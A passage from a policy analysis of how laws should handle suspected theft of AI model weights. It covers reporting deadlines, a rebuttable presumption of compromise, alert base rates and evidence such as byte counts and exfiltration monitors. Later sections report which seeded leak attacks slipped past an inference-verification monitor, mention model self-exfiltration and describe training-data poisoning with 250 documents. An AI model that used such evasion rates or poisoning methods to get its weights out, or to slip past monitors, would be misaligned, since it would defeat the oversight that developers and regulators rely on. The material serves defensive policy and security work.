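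Suppose a law required developers to report any copying of their weights. With complete logs, a reasonable-belief trigger and a presumption would lead to the same result. The developer would have to report if the logs showed a terabyte leaving the server for an unknown address, but not if they showed that almost nothing had left. The results could differ if 17 hours of logs were missing. Under the reasonable-belief trigger, the developer could argue that it had learned nothing to suggest copying. Under the presumption, it would have to report because it couldn't show that copying was unlikely.

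Under these state laws, an attorney general who sued over a missing report would ordinarily have to show that the developer had learned enough to form the belief. A presumption that shifted the burden of persuasion would instead make the developer show that its weights were probably safe. The state laws also lack HIPAA's reasonable-diligence rule, so a developer that never opens its logs may not learn the facts that would require it to report.

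Adding a presumption of copying to the three state laws would still change almost nothing. Even if a regulator presumed that the unknown account's user copied the weights, it could not require a report without also presuming that someone was injured, and nothing about the login suggests an injury.

### The EU's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice sets out how they can do this. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may decline to sign the code and show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

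Signing the Code gives a company a presumption in its favour. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. The presumption isn't absolute, because under the Code's terms adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets a separate deadline for each type of incident. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They have five days for "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. If a confirmed theft hurt nobody, a signatory would thus have to report it to the AI Office within five days but would not have to report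 it to California.

The five days start when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A provider must therefore know that there has been an incident and that its model was involved, but it need only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the breach.

This wording suits a model that causes harm better than a stolen model, which is involved in the theft but doesn't cause it. The suspicion it describes is also about a link between the model and a breach, so read literally, it doesn't cover a provider that merely suspects there was a breach. That is roughly the developer's position on copying in the 48-hour case.

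The developer should probably report anyway. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a non-exhaustive list, so a breach can be serious without any exfiltration. Two days of unexplained access to the weights of a company's best model is a strong candidate for a serious breach. In the first report, signatories may approximate the dates and must record which information they do not yet have. The developer would therefore note the 17 missing hours on the form, and the gap would not excuse it from filing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing. A provider that did not want to report could still argue that it had found no serious breach.

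The Code also requires more follow-up than the state laws do. Signatories must update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks, file a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep their documentation for at least five years. In all three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but does not have to.

### Investors and critical infrastructure

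Two US rules that legislators and regulators wrote for companies in general could also apply to AI developers.

The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), requires listed companies, which now include Anthropic, to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. A company has four business days to file a public notice, according to a summary on JD Supra. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* stresses that this period starts when the company determines that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The rule requires the company to make that determination without unreasonable delay.

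A company judging materiality should consider its reputation, its customer relationships and the chance of lawsuits as well as the direct cost. A confirmed theft of an AI company's best model would almost certainly be material. A possible theft is harder to judge. Investors would probably want to know about a substantial chance that a rival had the company's main product, but the company makes the first assessment and has an incentive to be optimistic.

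A company can also disclose an incident without calling it material. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 in the voluntary section of the form and 15 in the mandatory one. But a public filing is poorly suited to reporting a suspected theft of weights, because the thief can read it. The US attorney general can delay a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A confidential report to an agency with security expertise would avoid the problem.

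The other rule would come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It would require operators of critical infrastructure to report "substantial" cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

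CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline would also run from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Whether AI developers count as critical infrastructure will depend on the final rule, and many commenters on the proposed rule wanted a narrower scope. Even a covered developer could argue that an unexplained login, with no sign of copying, was not a substantial incident.

### A broader definition or a presumption

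| Regime | What must have happened | When the deadline starts | Would the 48-hour login require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury | On discovery (15 days) | No |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | The same | On determination or reasonable belief (72 hours) | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | On reasonable belief (72 hours) | No |
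| New York's 2025 draft | Access or theft that shows an increased risk of critical harm | On learning of it, or on reasonable belief (72 hours) | Probably, for a dangerous model |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | On awareness of the model's involvement (five days) | Probably |
| SEC rule | A material cybersecurity incident | On deciding that it is material (four business days) | Only if the company finds it material |
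| CIRCIA | A substantial incident at a covered organisation | On reasonable belief (72 hours) | Not yet, and perhaps not later |

The simplest remedy for the three states is to delete the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the first item in the definition. Developers would then have to report unauthorised access to weights even if it caused no death or injury, and the developer in the 48-hour case would have to report the login despite the missing logs.

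A definition that broad would also cover an engineer who opened the wrong folder. Legislators could borrow HIPAA's exception for employees' good-faith mistakes. They could also adapt the EU Code's exemption from its security commitments for models less capable than one anybody can already download. With those limits, the number of reports should be manageable, since few companies train models above the threshold.

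California has no review under way that would make this change. Its Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027, but this task does not include the definition of "critical safety incident". A federal law could bring the change sooner. All three states allow developers to comply through a designated federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, and the FRONTIER Act's definition would be stricter. The state laws may also face a federal challenge. DWT called New York's and California's laws "prime targets" for the Trump administration's campaign against state regulation of AI.

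A broader definition would require the developer to report the login, but it would not establish what to assume if the investigation could not determine whether the weights were copied. The developer could leave its first report unchanged under the state laws, or keep filing updates with no new information under the EU Code. A presumption could set a date, perhaps 60 days after the first report, from which the agency would treat the weights as copied unless the developer had shown that copying was unlikely.

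## Which anomalies should trigger the presumption

The trigger has to be narrower than "access anomaly". Most access anomalies are trivial, such as a mistyped password or an outsider's program probing thousands of internet addresses at random. An unknown account rarely spends two days on a weights server. If a developer's systems raise 1,000 alerts in a year and one of them marks a theft, a rule that presumed compromise on every alert would be wrong 999 times.

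### How few alerts come from real attacks

Some of the most detailed public figures come from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied about 115 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring raised between 2018 and 2022. Alerts averaged about 134,000 a day until August 2020 and 25,000 a day from that December, after the centre began blocking some attackers automatically. The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

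| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 27% |
| Benign trigger (a correct alert about legitimate activity) | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Even the 0.01% overstates how many attacks there were, because those 1,114 alerts came from three incidents, and one break-in through a misconfigured database produced 1,101 of them. Across all alerts, there was about one incident for every 4.8 million.

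Network alerts also failed to reveal four of the 11 successful attacks over the full four years, mostly because the attacker took or sent very little data. A terabyte of weights leaving a server should be easier to spot, but the theft of an AI agent's access token might be missed because the token is as small as a password.

A server that holds weights should be much quieter than an academic network open to researchers around the world. Published counts vary enormously in any case. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and finds no standard benchmark. At one company, just six detection rules raised 15,060 alerts in a week, which included a simulated attack, according to Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*

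Attacks are so rare that even a very good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and only one in 1,000 of the harmless ones, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

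Combining several signals separates real alerts from false ones better than relying on one. Uetz and colleagues scored alerts by their severity, number, variety, rarity and irregular timing. Across eight datasets, the combined score ranked a real alert above a false one about 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. A legal trigger should likewise require several facts together. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how security teams already narrow their detection rules to cut false alarms. Tying the trigger to single alerts would give them another reason to do so.

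### When a precaution is worth its cost

A presumption can be wrong most of the time and still be worth having. Let p be the chance that an event is a compromise, K the cost of treating a harmless event as one, and L the loss from missing a real one. Treating the event as a compromise has an expected cost of K(1 − p), because the cost is wasted only if the event was harmless. Ignoring it has an expected cost of pL. Acting is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than K(1 − p), which rearranges to:

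p > K/(K + L)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a general version of this threshold. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

If missing a theft is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then K = 1, L = 99 and the threshold is 1%. An alert with a one-in-1,000 chance of indicating a theft is well below that threshold. Presuming compromise on every such alert would make sense only if a missed theft were more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

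Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a regulator doesn't have to put a dollar value on a stolen model. But L should include only the harm that a prompt warning could prevent, because reporting a theft doesn't undo it. For example, a warned government might prepare for attacks that use the model, or help the developer keep the same intruder away from its next model.

K depends on what the presumption leads to. A confidential report is fairly cheap, but suspending the model for every customer might cost 50 times as much. If suspension prevented no more harm than the report, the threshold would rise from 1% to 34%.

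All of these inputs are illustrative and hard to estimate, and Axelsson called his own starting probabilities subjective. A developer that could choose p for each incident would also be tempted to choose a low value. Legislators would do better to use the formula once, when they decide which kinds of event should trigger the presumption.

### What a clean investigation proves

Suppose an unexplained login has a 5% chance of being a theft, and the developer searches its logs and finds no trace of copying. How much this lowers the 5% depends on log coverage, which is the chance that existing records would show a compromise if one had happened.

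Call log coverage d, and assume that the logs never contain false traces of a theft. A clean search then leaves two possibilities: a theft that the logs missed, with probability p(1 − d), or no theft at all, with probability 1 − p. The remaining chance of theft is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Log coverage | Chance of theft after a clean search, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 65% | 1.8% |
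| 30% | 3.6% |
| None | 5% |

With a threshold of 1%, a developer with 90% coverage rebuts the presumption and one with 30% coverage does not, even if both truthfully report that they found nothing. A developer starting from a 5% probability of compromise would need coverage of about 81%.

In the 48-hour case, the surviving network logs cover 31 hours, or 65% of the time. If a thief was equally likely to copy the weights at any hour, the remaining chance of theft is about 1.8%, which is too high. Even that estimate is optimistic, because an intruder who filled the disk on purpose would have copied the weights while nothing was being recorded, and the logs would have almost no chance of capturing the theft.

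The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how easily people can overestimate coverage. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders but heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, later estimated the chance of detecting beacons within range at 77%. In 2011 searchers found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and both beacons had probably failed in the crash.

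The 77% already allowed for broken beacons. The chance of hearing at least one was 92% if each beacon survived or failed independently, but 72% if they survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues gave the second possibility three times the weight of the first. Two sets of logs on the same disk can also fail together, so a regulator shouldn't count them as two independent checks.

Stone and colleagues also capped their estimates for the sensors at 90%, because operators' own estimates tend to be optimistic. A regulator could also cap log coverage at 90%. A search that found nothing could then clear a developer whose initial probability of compromise was 5%, but it could not bring an initial probability of 20% below 2.4%. A developer that started at 20% would need some other evidence, such as a physical limit on egress.

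### Three classes of trigger

These calculations suggest sorting access anomalies into three classes.

| Trigger | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| A failed attempt | A blocked scan or rejected password | The developer checks that the attempt failed |
| Confirmed unauthorised access to a system that can reach the asset | An unknown account on a weights server, with complete logs | An inquiry with a deadline |
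| Confirmed access with logs missing or altered | The 48-hour login | A presumption of compromise |

Failed attempts are too common to report. The Illinois centre's systems blocked almost four million, mostly automated scans, in under two years. Developers still need to check that an attempt really failed, and to judge an intrusion by what the intruder could eventually reach. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident-response firm, found that one criminal group often breaks in and hands its access to another. The median time before that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An intruder who starts on an unimportant laptop may therefore reach a weights server before anyone reads the first alert.

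Confirmed access should start an inquiry but need not raise a presumption of copying straight away. HIPAA and the two FTC rules do presume a breach or acquisition from access alone, but searching a computing cluster takes far more work than assessing a misdirected letter, and good logs may settle the matter within days. "Confirmed" should mean that the developer has established that someone got in without permission, which is a stricter standard than the "reasonable belief" in state reporting laws. No presumption is needed if the inquiry finds a copy, but if the deadline passes and the developer still can't show that its logs would have recorded any copying, the case should move into the third class.

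The *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021), from the EU's board of privacy regulators (the EDPB), make a similar distinction. In one example, ransomware hit a small manufacturer whose logs traced every flow of data out of the company and showed none during the attack. The data was already encrypted and the company quickly restored it from a backup, so it did not have to notify the regulator. But the EDPB warns that sophisticated malware can edit logs, so unless the company sends its logs to a central server, a missing entry doesn't prove that no data left. If the details of the access are uncertain, the company should assume the worse scenario when it assesses the risk.

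Companies already end up presuming compromise informally. Mandiant warns that victims with gaps in their logs risk being "forced to assume and disclose a worst-case data theft".

Missing logs should trigger the presumption only if they would have shown copying during the period of access. Logs that the developer never kept should count as missing, since their absence leaves the same uncertainty. Logs lost because a disk filled up should not trigger the presumption if there is no sign of an intruder.

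Logs that someone deliberately altered or deleted are more worrying than logs lost by accident. A full disk mainly reduces log coverage, but deliberate deletion is also a sign that theft is more likely, because a contractor running a forgotten test has little reason to erase the evidence. If deletion raised the estimated chance of theft before a search from 5% to 30%, a search with 30% coverage that found nothing would still leave a 23% chance.

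Even in the third class, most presumptions could be wrong. If the remaining chance of compromise is 3.6%, about 27 in 28 developers would have lost nothing. That error rate may be acceptable if the presumption leads only to a confidential report, but not if it leads to a fine.

### Insiders, contractors, cloud hosts and late discovery

An insider can steal weights using a valid login. *Improvements Are Needed for an Effective User Behavior Analytics Capability* (2022), a report by the US Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA), defines an insider threat as an employee or contractor with authorised access who could intentionally misuse it. Engineers open weight files as part of their jobs, so presuming theft whenever the logs have a gap would nearly always be wrong. For insiders, the trigger should require evidence of misuse, such as copying entire weight files when no task required it. The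 rule would treat such misuse as unauthorised access even though the login was valid.

North Korean IT workers have obtained remote jobs under false identities, and in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, they had access for a median of 122 days before anyone noticed. Once a developer discovers such an insider, it should treat all of that person's access as unauthorised from the first day. However, its records may be poor. FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog calls on IRS to step up insider threat monitoring* reports that the same Treasury audit found information missing for 67% of the systems on a key insider-threat list at the US tax agency.

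Contractors cause the opposite problem, because legitimate work can look like an attack. The most persistent "attacker" that Yang and colleagues found at the Illinois centre, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the centre's security team had set up but not documented. Developers should therefore have a few days to find an unknown account's owner before the rule treats the account as unauthorised.

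If the weights are on rented machines, the developer's own logs may not be enough to detect theft. Cloud companies use software called a hypervisor to run many virtual machines on one physical computer. Mandiant reports that attackers who control the hypervisor can clone a virtual machine's disk without logging in to the machine. The developer's server logs would show no sign of this kind of theft.

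"A system that can reach the asset" should therefore include the cloud host's management systems. An intrusion there should trigger the presumption only for customers whose machines the intruder could control, and the host would also need a duty to notify them. If the host refused to share its records, the presumption could still justify a warning, because the weights may have been stolen regardless of who is at fault. But any penalty for withholding records should fall on the host.

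Late discovery will often put a case in the third class. Intruders who used the stealthy program BRICKSTORM stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. If copying was equally likely on any day, 90 days of logs would give coverage of at most 23%, and finding no sign of copying in them would lower a 5% suspicion only to 3.9%. The presumption should apply even if the older logs expired under an ordinary retention policy, because a warning is needed whenever copying might have happened, even if no one was careless. Evidence from outside the company should also be able to trigger the presumption. In 34% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, an outside organisation told the victim about the intrusion, and in another 14% the attackers did.

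A late warning may prevent less harm, though. By the time a developer discovers a year-old intrusion, anyone may be able to download an equally capable model, which would make L smaller.

### Weights that anyone can download

Openly released weights are not secret, so missing an unauthorised copy causes no loss. L is therefore zero, and the threshold becomes K/K, or 100%. No level of suspicion can exceed that, so the rule should never presume that someone has copied the weights.

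An intruder who replaced the official file could give a tampered model to everyone who downloads it, so confirmed unauthorized write access to that file should still start an inquiry. The developer can usually settle the inquiry quickly by checking the file against a cryptographic fingerprint stored elsewhere.

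## What evidence could show that weights or training data are safe

Once the presumption applies, the developer has to show that copying was unlikely. For weights, the most convincing evidence is often a comparison of the file's size with the amount of data that could have left the developer's systems, because the file is huge and a thief needs nearly all of it. It is harder to show that training data is safe, because a thief can profit from a small part of it and an intruder can do harm by changing a few hundred records.

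### Counting the bytes that left

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Suppose complete counters show that 30 GB left the server during the 48 hours. Even if every byte belonged to the weights, at most 3% of the file left by the routes the counters measured. Developers can also shrink a model to 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. That version takes up 500 GB, so the same 30 GB could be up to 6% of it. In general, if E bytes left and the model has N parameters of b bits each, the largest share that could have left is:

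E / (N × b/8)

Compression would raise the share only modestly, because trained weights look nearly random. Apart from that, the limit holds however the thief disguised the data, so it is better evidence than a search for suspicious-looking transfers.

In the 48-hour case, the developer has lost 17 hours of network logs, but it may not need them. Network switches usually keep a running total of the data they have sent. The difference between a reading from before the login and one from after the team closed the account would cap how much data could have left in between, including during the hours when the server's disk was full. The readings have to come from a device that the intruder could not reset, such as the cloud provider's switch. A regulator should probably ask for these readings first.

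The count does not rule out theft. The intruder may have had an earlier account and taken the data in small transfers. At 30 GB every two days, copying a terabyte would take about 67 days. Data may also have left by a route nobody measured, such as a backup system with its own connection. Someone could even have carried the weights out of the building, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

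Copies may also exist outside the developer's own network. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms among the places where customers could use Claude Opus 4.6. Counters on a developer's network would miss a theft from a partner's network, so the developer needs an inventory of every copy. RAND treats keeping all copies on a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

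Counting outbound data does little to protect anything small. The key to an encrypted backup is a few dozen bytes long, so a thief who already had the backup would need to extract almost no more data to read it. A developer that customises an openly released model may also keep its own additions in a file of less than a gigabyte.

### Limits, logs and sealed hardware

If there is no count of how much data left a system, a cap on outgoing data can be used instead. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" caps on the systems that hold its weights, and explains that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. By February 2026, Anthropic had put these caps first in a list of ten notable controls, but said only that they make theft slower and easier to detect. The list does not give the rate, which a regulator would need to calculate how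 much data could have left.

A cap is evidence of safety only if it covered every route and the intruder could not lift it. In 2025, Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in general, so a regulator should ask which exceptions applied to the server in question. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, others ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

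Access logs can provide more direct evidence by showing whether the unknown account ever opened the weight file. If a complete log shows that it did not, the missing network records matter much less. A log is tamper-evident if any later change to it leaves a trace, for example because another system holds a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of each entry. Such a log can show that nobody rewrote the entries, but not that the system recorded every access. For example, an intruder who controlled the logging software at the time could have stopped it from recording their access.

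Anthropic reports central logging with automated searches for anomalies, although centralizing a log doesn't by itself make tampering detectable. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve each request for access to weights, so investigators can check the log against the approval records. If the log shows that an account read the weights and nobody approved it, the account got around the controls.

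Encryption keys held in hardware offer narrower proof. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a device that decrypts data but never releases the key, so anyone who copied only the encrypted file cannot run the model. This assumes that the intruder neither got the device to decrypt the file nor copied the weights after someone else had decrypted them. On a server that can read the weights, as in the 48-hour case, the device's record of who requested decryption would be better evidence than the encryption. The "hardware security keys" in Anthropic's list are instead employee login tokens, which protect against fake login pages.

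Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model is running. Special chips keep the data encrypted in memory and issue a signed statement of which software they are running. Together, the encryption and the statement can prove that only approved software handled the weights, even on a rented machine whose host had been hacked. The weights could still be stolen if the chip has an exploitable flaw or if someone can use the approved software to copy them out. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as a strategic next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. Confidential computing isn't among the ten controls that Anthropic listed in 2026.

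### Which attackers the evidence would withstand

An intruder skilled enough to steal the weights may also be able to falsify the records that would reveal the theft. A regulator can therefore use RAND's five security levels, which rank systems by the attackers they could probably stop, as a rough guide to how far it should trust a developer's evidence.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Evidence that RAND's measures would produce |
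|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A basic access log |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | A log of all sensitive interactions, and tracking of copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Records from restricted interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits enforced by hardware, and logs that hardware protects |
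| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Records from a storage network with no outside connection |

At security level 4, RAND wants the most important safeguards built into hardware because it no longer trusts software to provide them. A clean log from ordinary software may be good evidence that a criminal gang did not take the weights, but it is much weaker evidence that an intelligence service did not.

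In the 48-hour case, nobody knows which kind of intruder was involved. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop most attackers outside governments. Their scope explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety policy, reports that Anthropic has committed to at least this standard for models that cross its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A developer with only these protections could probably rebut a suspicion of ordinary crime, but to rebut a suspicion of state theft it would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as readings from a switch outside its own network.

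A regulator could demand evidence that a developer's security would withstand any attacker, but RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, its highest security level. If that is still true, every developer would fail such a test and the presumption would no longer be rebuttable. RAND's experts also disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

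Level 4 is a more reasonable standard because it covers more common attacks. RAND includes states that can run more than 100 operations of this kind a year, whereas level 5 concerns only a handful. The regulator could accept level 4 evidence and record that it does not rule out a top-priority operation by a major power. It should also record which asset the evidence concerns because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research know-how only at level 2.

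### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

Byte counts work best on a server that stores weights and sends out little data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a server running a model for customers may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. Its normal traffic could exceed the size of the model within days, and an intruder who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

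Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting data hidden in a model's answers by re-running a random sample of them on a trusted server. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using a starting number called a seed, so the server should produce almost the same answer when given the same model, prompt and seed. The server flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have chosen with that seed. If 1% of answers carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

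The match is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between computations can change a token. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5% of the points in the answers branched. So the check has to tolerate some harmless mismatches, and an intruder can hide a little data among them.

The researchers calculated the most information an intruder could send using only tokens the check would accept. They gave 500 prompts from real conversations to four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, generated answers of up to 500 tokens, and added up how much those answers could hide. They did not stage a theft, so the result is an upper limit on what an intruder could leak, not a detection rate. For the largest model, the limit was under 0.5% of what the answers could carry without the check. At that rate, if a server sent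 out a terabyte of answers a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. In 48 hours, at most about 1% of the file could leave this way unnoticed.

The paper's false-alarm rate is unclear. It is under 0.01, or 1%, in the abstract but 0.01% in the introduction. The rate applies to each token, so if false alarms were independent, an honest 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one at a rate of 0.01%, and over a 99% chance at 1%.

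Rinberg and colleagues advise treating the signals as "probabilistic indicators rather than definitive evidence of compromise", partly because a software bug can also cause mismatches. A clean result can be relied on only if the logs of questions and answers are complete, the intruder could neither reach the trusted server nor predict which answers it would sample, and nothing left by another route, such as an engineer's laptop.

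### Monitoring that never stops

A check that runs on every answer for years will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, unless its design allows for that. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a monitor with a fixed limit on false alarms however long it runs.

The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by:

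1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contained a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it did not. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, made from a period when the server was known to be honest. The value λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts and depends only on earlier answers. On an honest server, A averages no more than q, so the multiplier averages no more than 1 and the score has no tendency to grow. The chance of the score ever reaching 200, where the monitor raises an alarm, is therefore at most 1 in 200. Adding 0.5% for the chance that q was set too low limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1%. In practice the monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious".

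The researchers calibrated the monitor on 250 honest answers from each of four open models. They tested it on another 250, resampled into 1,000 streams of 250 answers, and it raised no false alarms. They also simulated an attacker who did not know the seed, which the monitor detected in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A second simulated attacker knew the seed and could choose how fast to leak. The table shows the share of the second attacker's streams that the monitor detected.

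| Model | Slow leak | Medium leak | Faster leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor caught nothing in half of these 12 tests. The two models on which it did worst also produce more harmless mismatches, which make an intruder harder to detect. The value of an absence of alarms as evidence therefore depends on the model and the attacker. No alarms over 250 answers would be equivalent to almost 100% log coverage against an attacker without the seed, but to no coverage against an attacker with the seed on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A developer that offers an absence of alarms as rebuttal evidence should have to show how the monitor performs on the developer's own model against an attacker with the seed.

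Even the leaks that the monitor missed were slow. The fastest, on OLMoE-1B-7B, carried less than 0.05 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 170 trillion tokens, or nearly two years for a server sending a terabyte of text a day (at about four bytes per token). A longer test might also have caught some of these leaks. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such rates still allow the theft of small secrets, which would include an agent's access token.

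They also tested the 2025 rule, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It caught none of the streams from the attacker without the seed and raised false alarms on every honest stream in the same comparison. The test was somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately let each developer decide how to combine evidence from many tokens. But it shows that a regulator shouldn't treat a single flagged token as a sign of theft.

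The new monitor's guarantee depends on calibrating it during an honest period. If an intruder was already on the server during calibration, the monitor may have learned to treat the leak as normal. This is a serious weakness because some intruders stay for more than a year. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote both papers, but Anthropic's 2026 list includes neither method. However, Rinberg and colleagues thank a colleague for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings", so someone appears to have tried it.

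### Stolen copies and imitations

The absence of a model's copy online is weak evidence that its weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If 5% of stolen models surfaced within a year, a year without a sighting would lower an estimated 5% chance of theft only to about 4.8%. Searching the internet is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, and finding a copy whose weights match the original's would prove that the model had been compromised.

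A rival model that behaves very like the developer's is also weak evidence of theft, because the rival may have used distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model large numbers of questions through its public interface and trains another model on the answers. The new model behaves similarly, though often less well, but its weights are different. Distillation doesn't require access to the original weights, so nothing unusual appears in the logs of the server that stores them.

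Drafters should define the presumed compromise as copying the weights and deal with distillation separately. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 ways to attack model weights because its report, which helps companies decide what to defend against, covers mimicry as well as copying. But the evidence of distillation is in customers' accounts, where the developer can see how many questions each one asked, and Rinberg and colleagues note that distillation calls for entirely different defences. If the presumed fact were "someone acquired the model's capabilities", which is close to the wording of H.R. 8283, a developer could prove that no weights had left its systems and still fail to rebut the presumption.

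If investigators can obtain the rival's weights, they can usually tell a stolen copy from a distilled model. A stolen copy shares most of its weight values with the original, even after some further training, while a distilled model trained from scratch does not.

### Training data that someone read and data that someone changed

A byte count that nearly shows the weights are safe may be weak evidence that training data is safe. RAND cited a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. The 30 GB in the example would be at most 0.3% of such a dataset, but it could hold 15 million private messages at two kilobytes each, the average that Rinberg and colleagues assumed for chatbot traffic. For data about people, a regulator should therefore look at how many records could have left rather than at the percentage.

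The developer depends mainly on access logs, despite their limits, to show that nobody read the data. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the file contains no evidence of whether anyone read it.

Alteration is much easier to rule out if the developer hashed each file before the intrusion and stored the hashes where an intruder could not change them. If new hashes match the stored ones, the files are the same, because the chance of two different files sharing a modern hash is negligible. If a hash does not match, the developer can compare that file with a trusted backup to find the changed records.

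Matching hashes prove that the data has not changed since the developer first hashed it, but not that it was clean then. Backups have the same limitation. If an intruder has had access for a year, last month's backup may also contain the altered records, so the developer needs copies that predate the first known access. Datasets that grow every day need new hashes for each version. The training software should also check the hashes as it loads the files, since a clean check a week later does not show which data the model was trained on.

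An exact check is necessary because very small changes can matter. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase.

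Attacks with 100 poisoned documents did not work reliably, but attacks with 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

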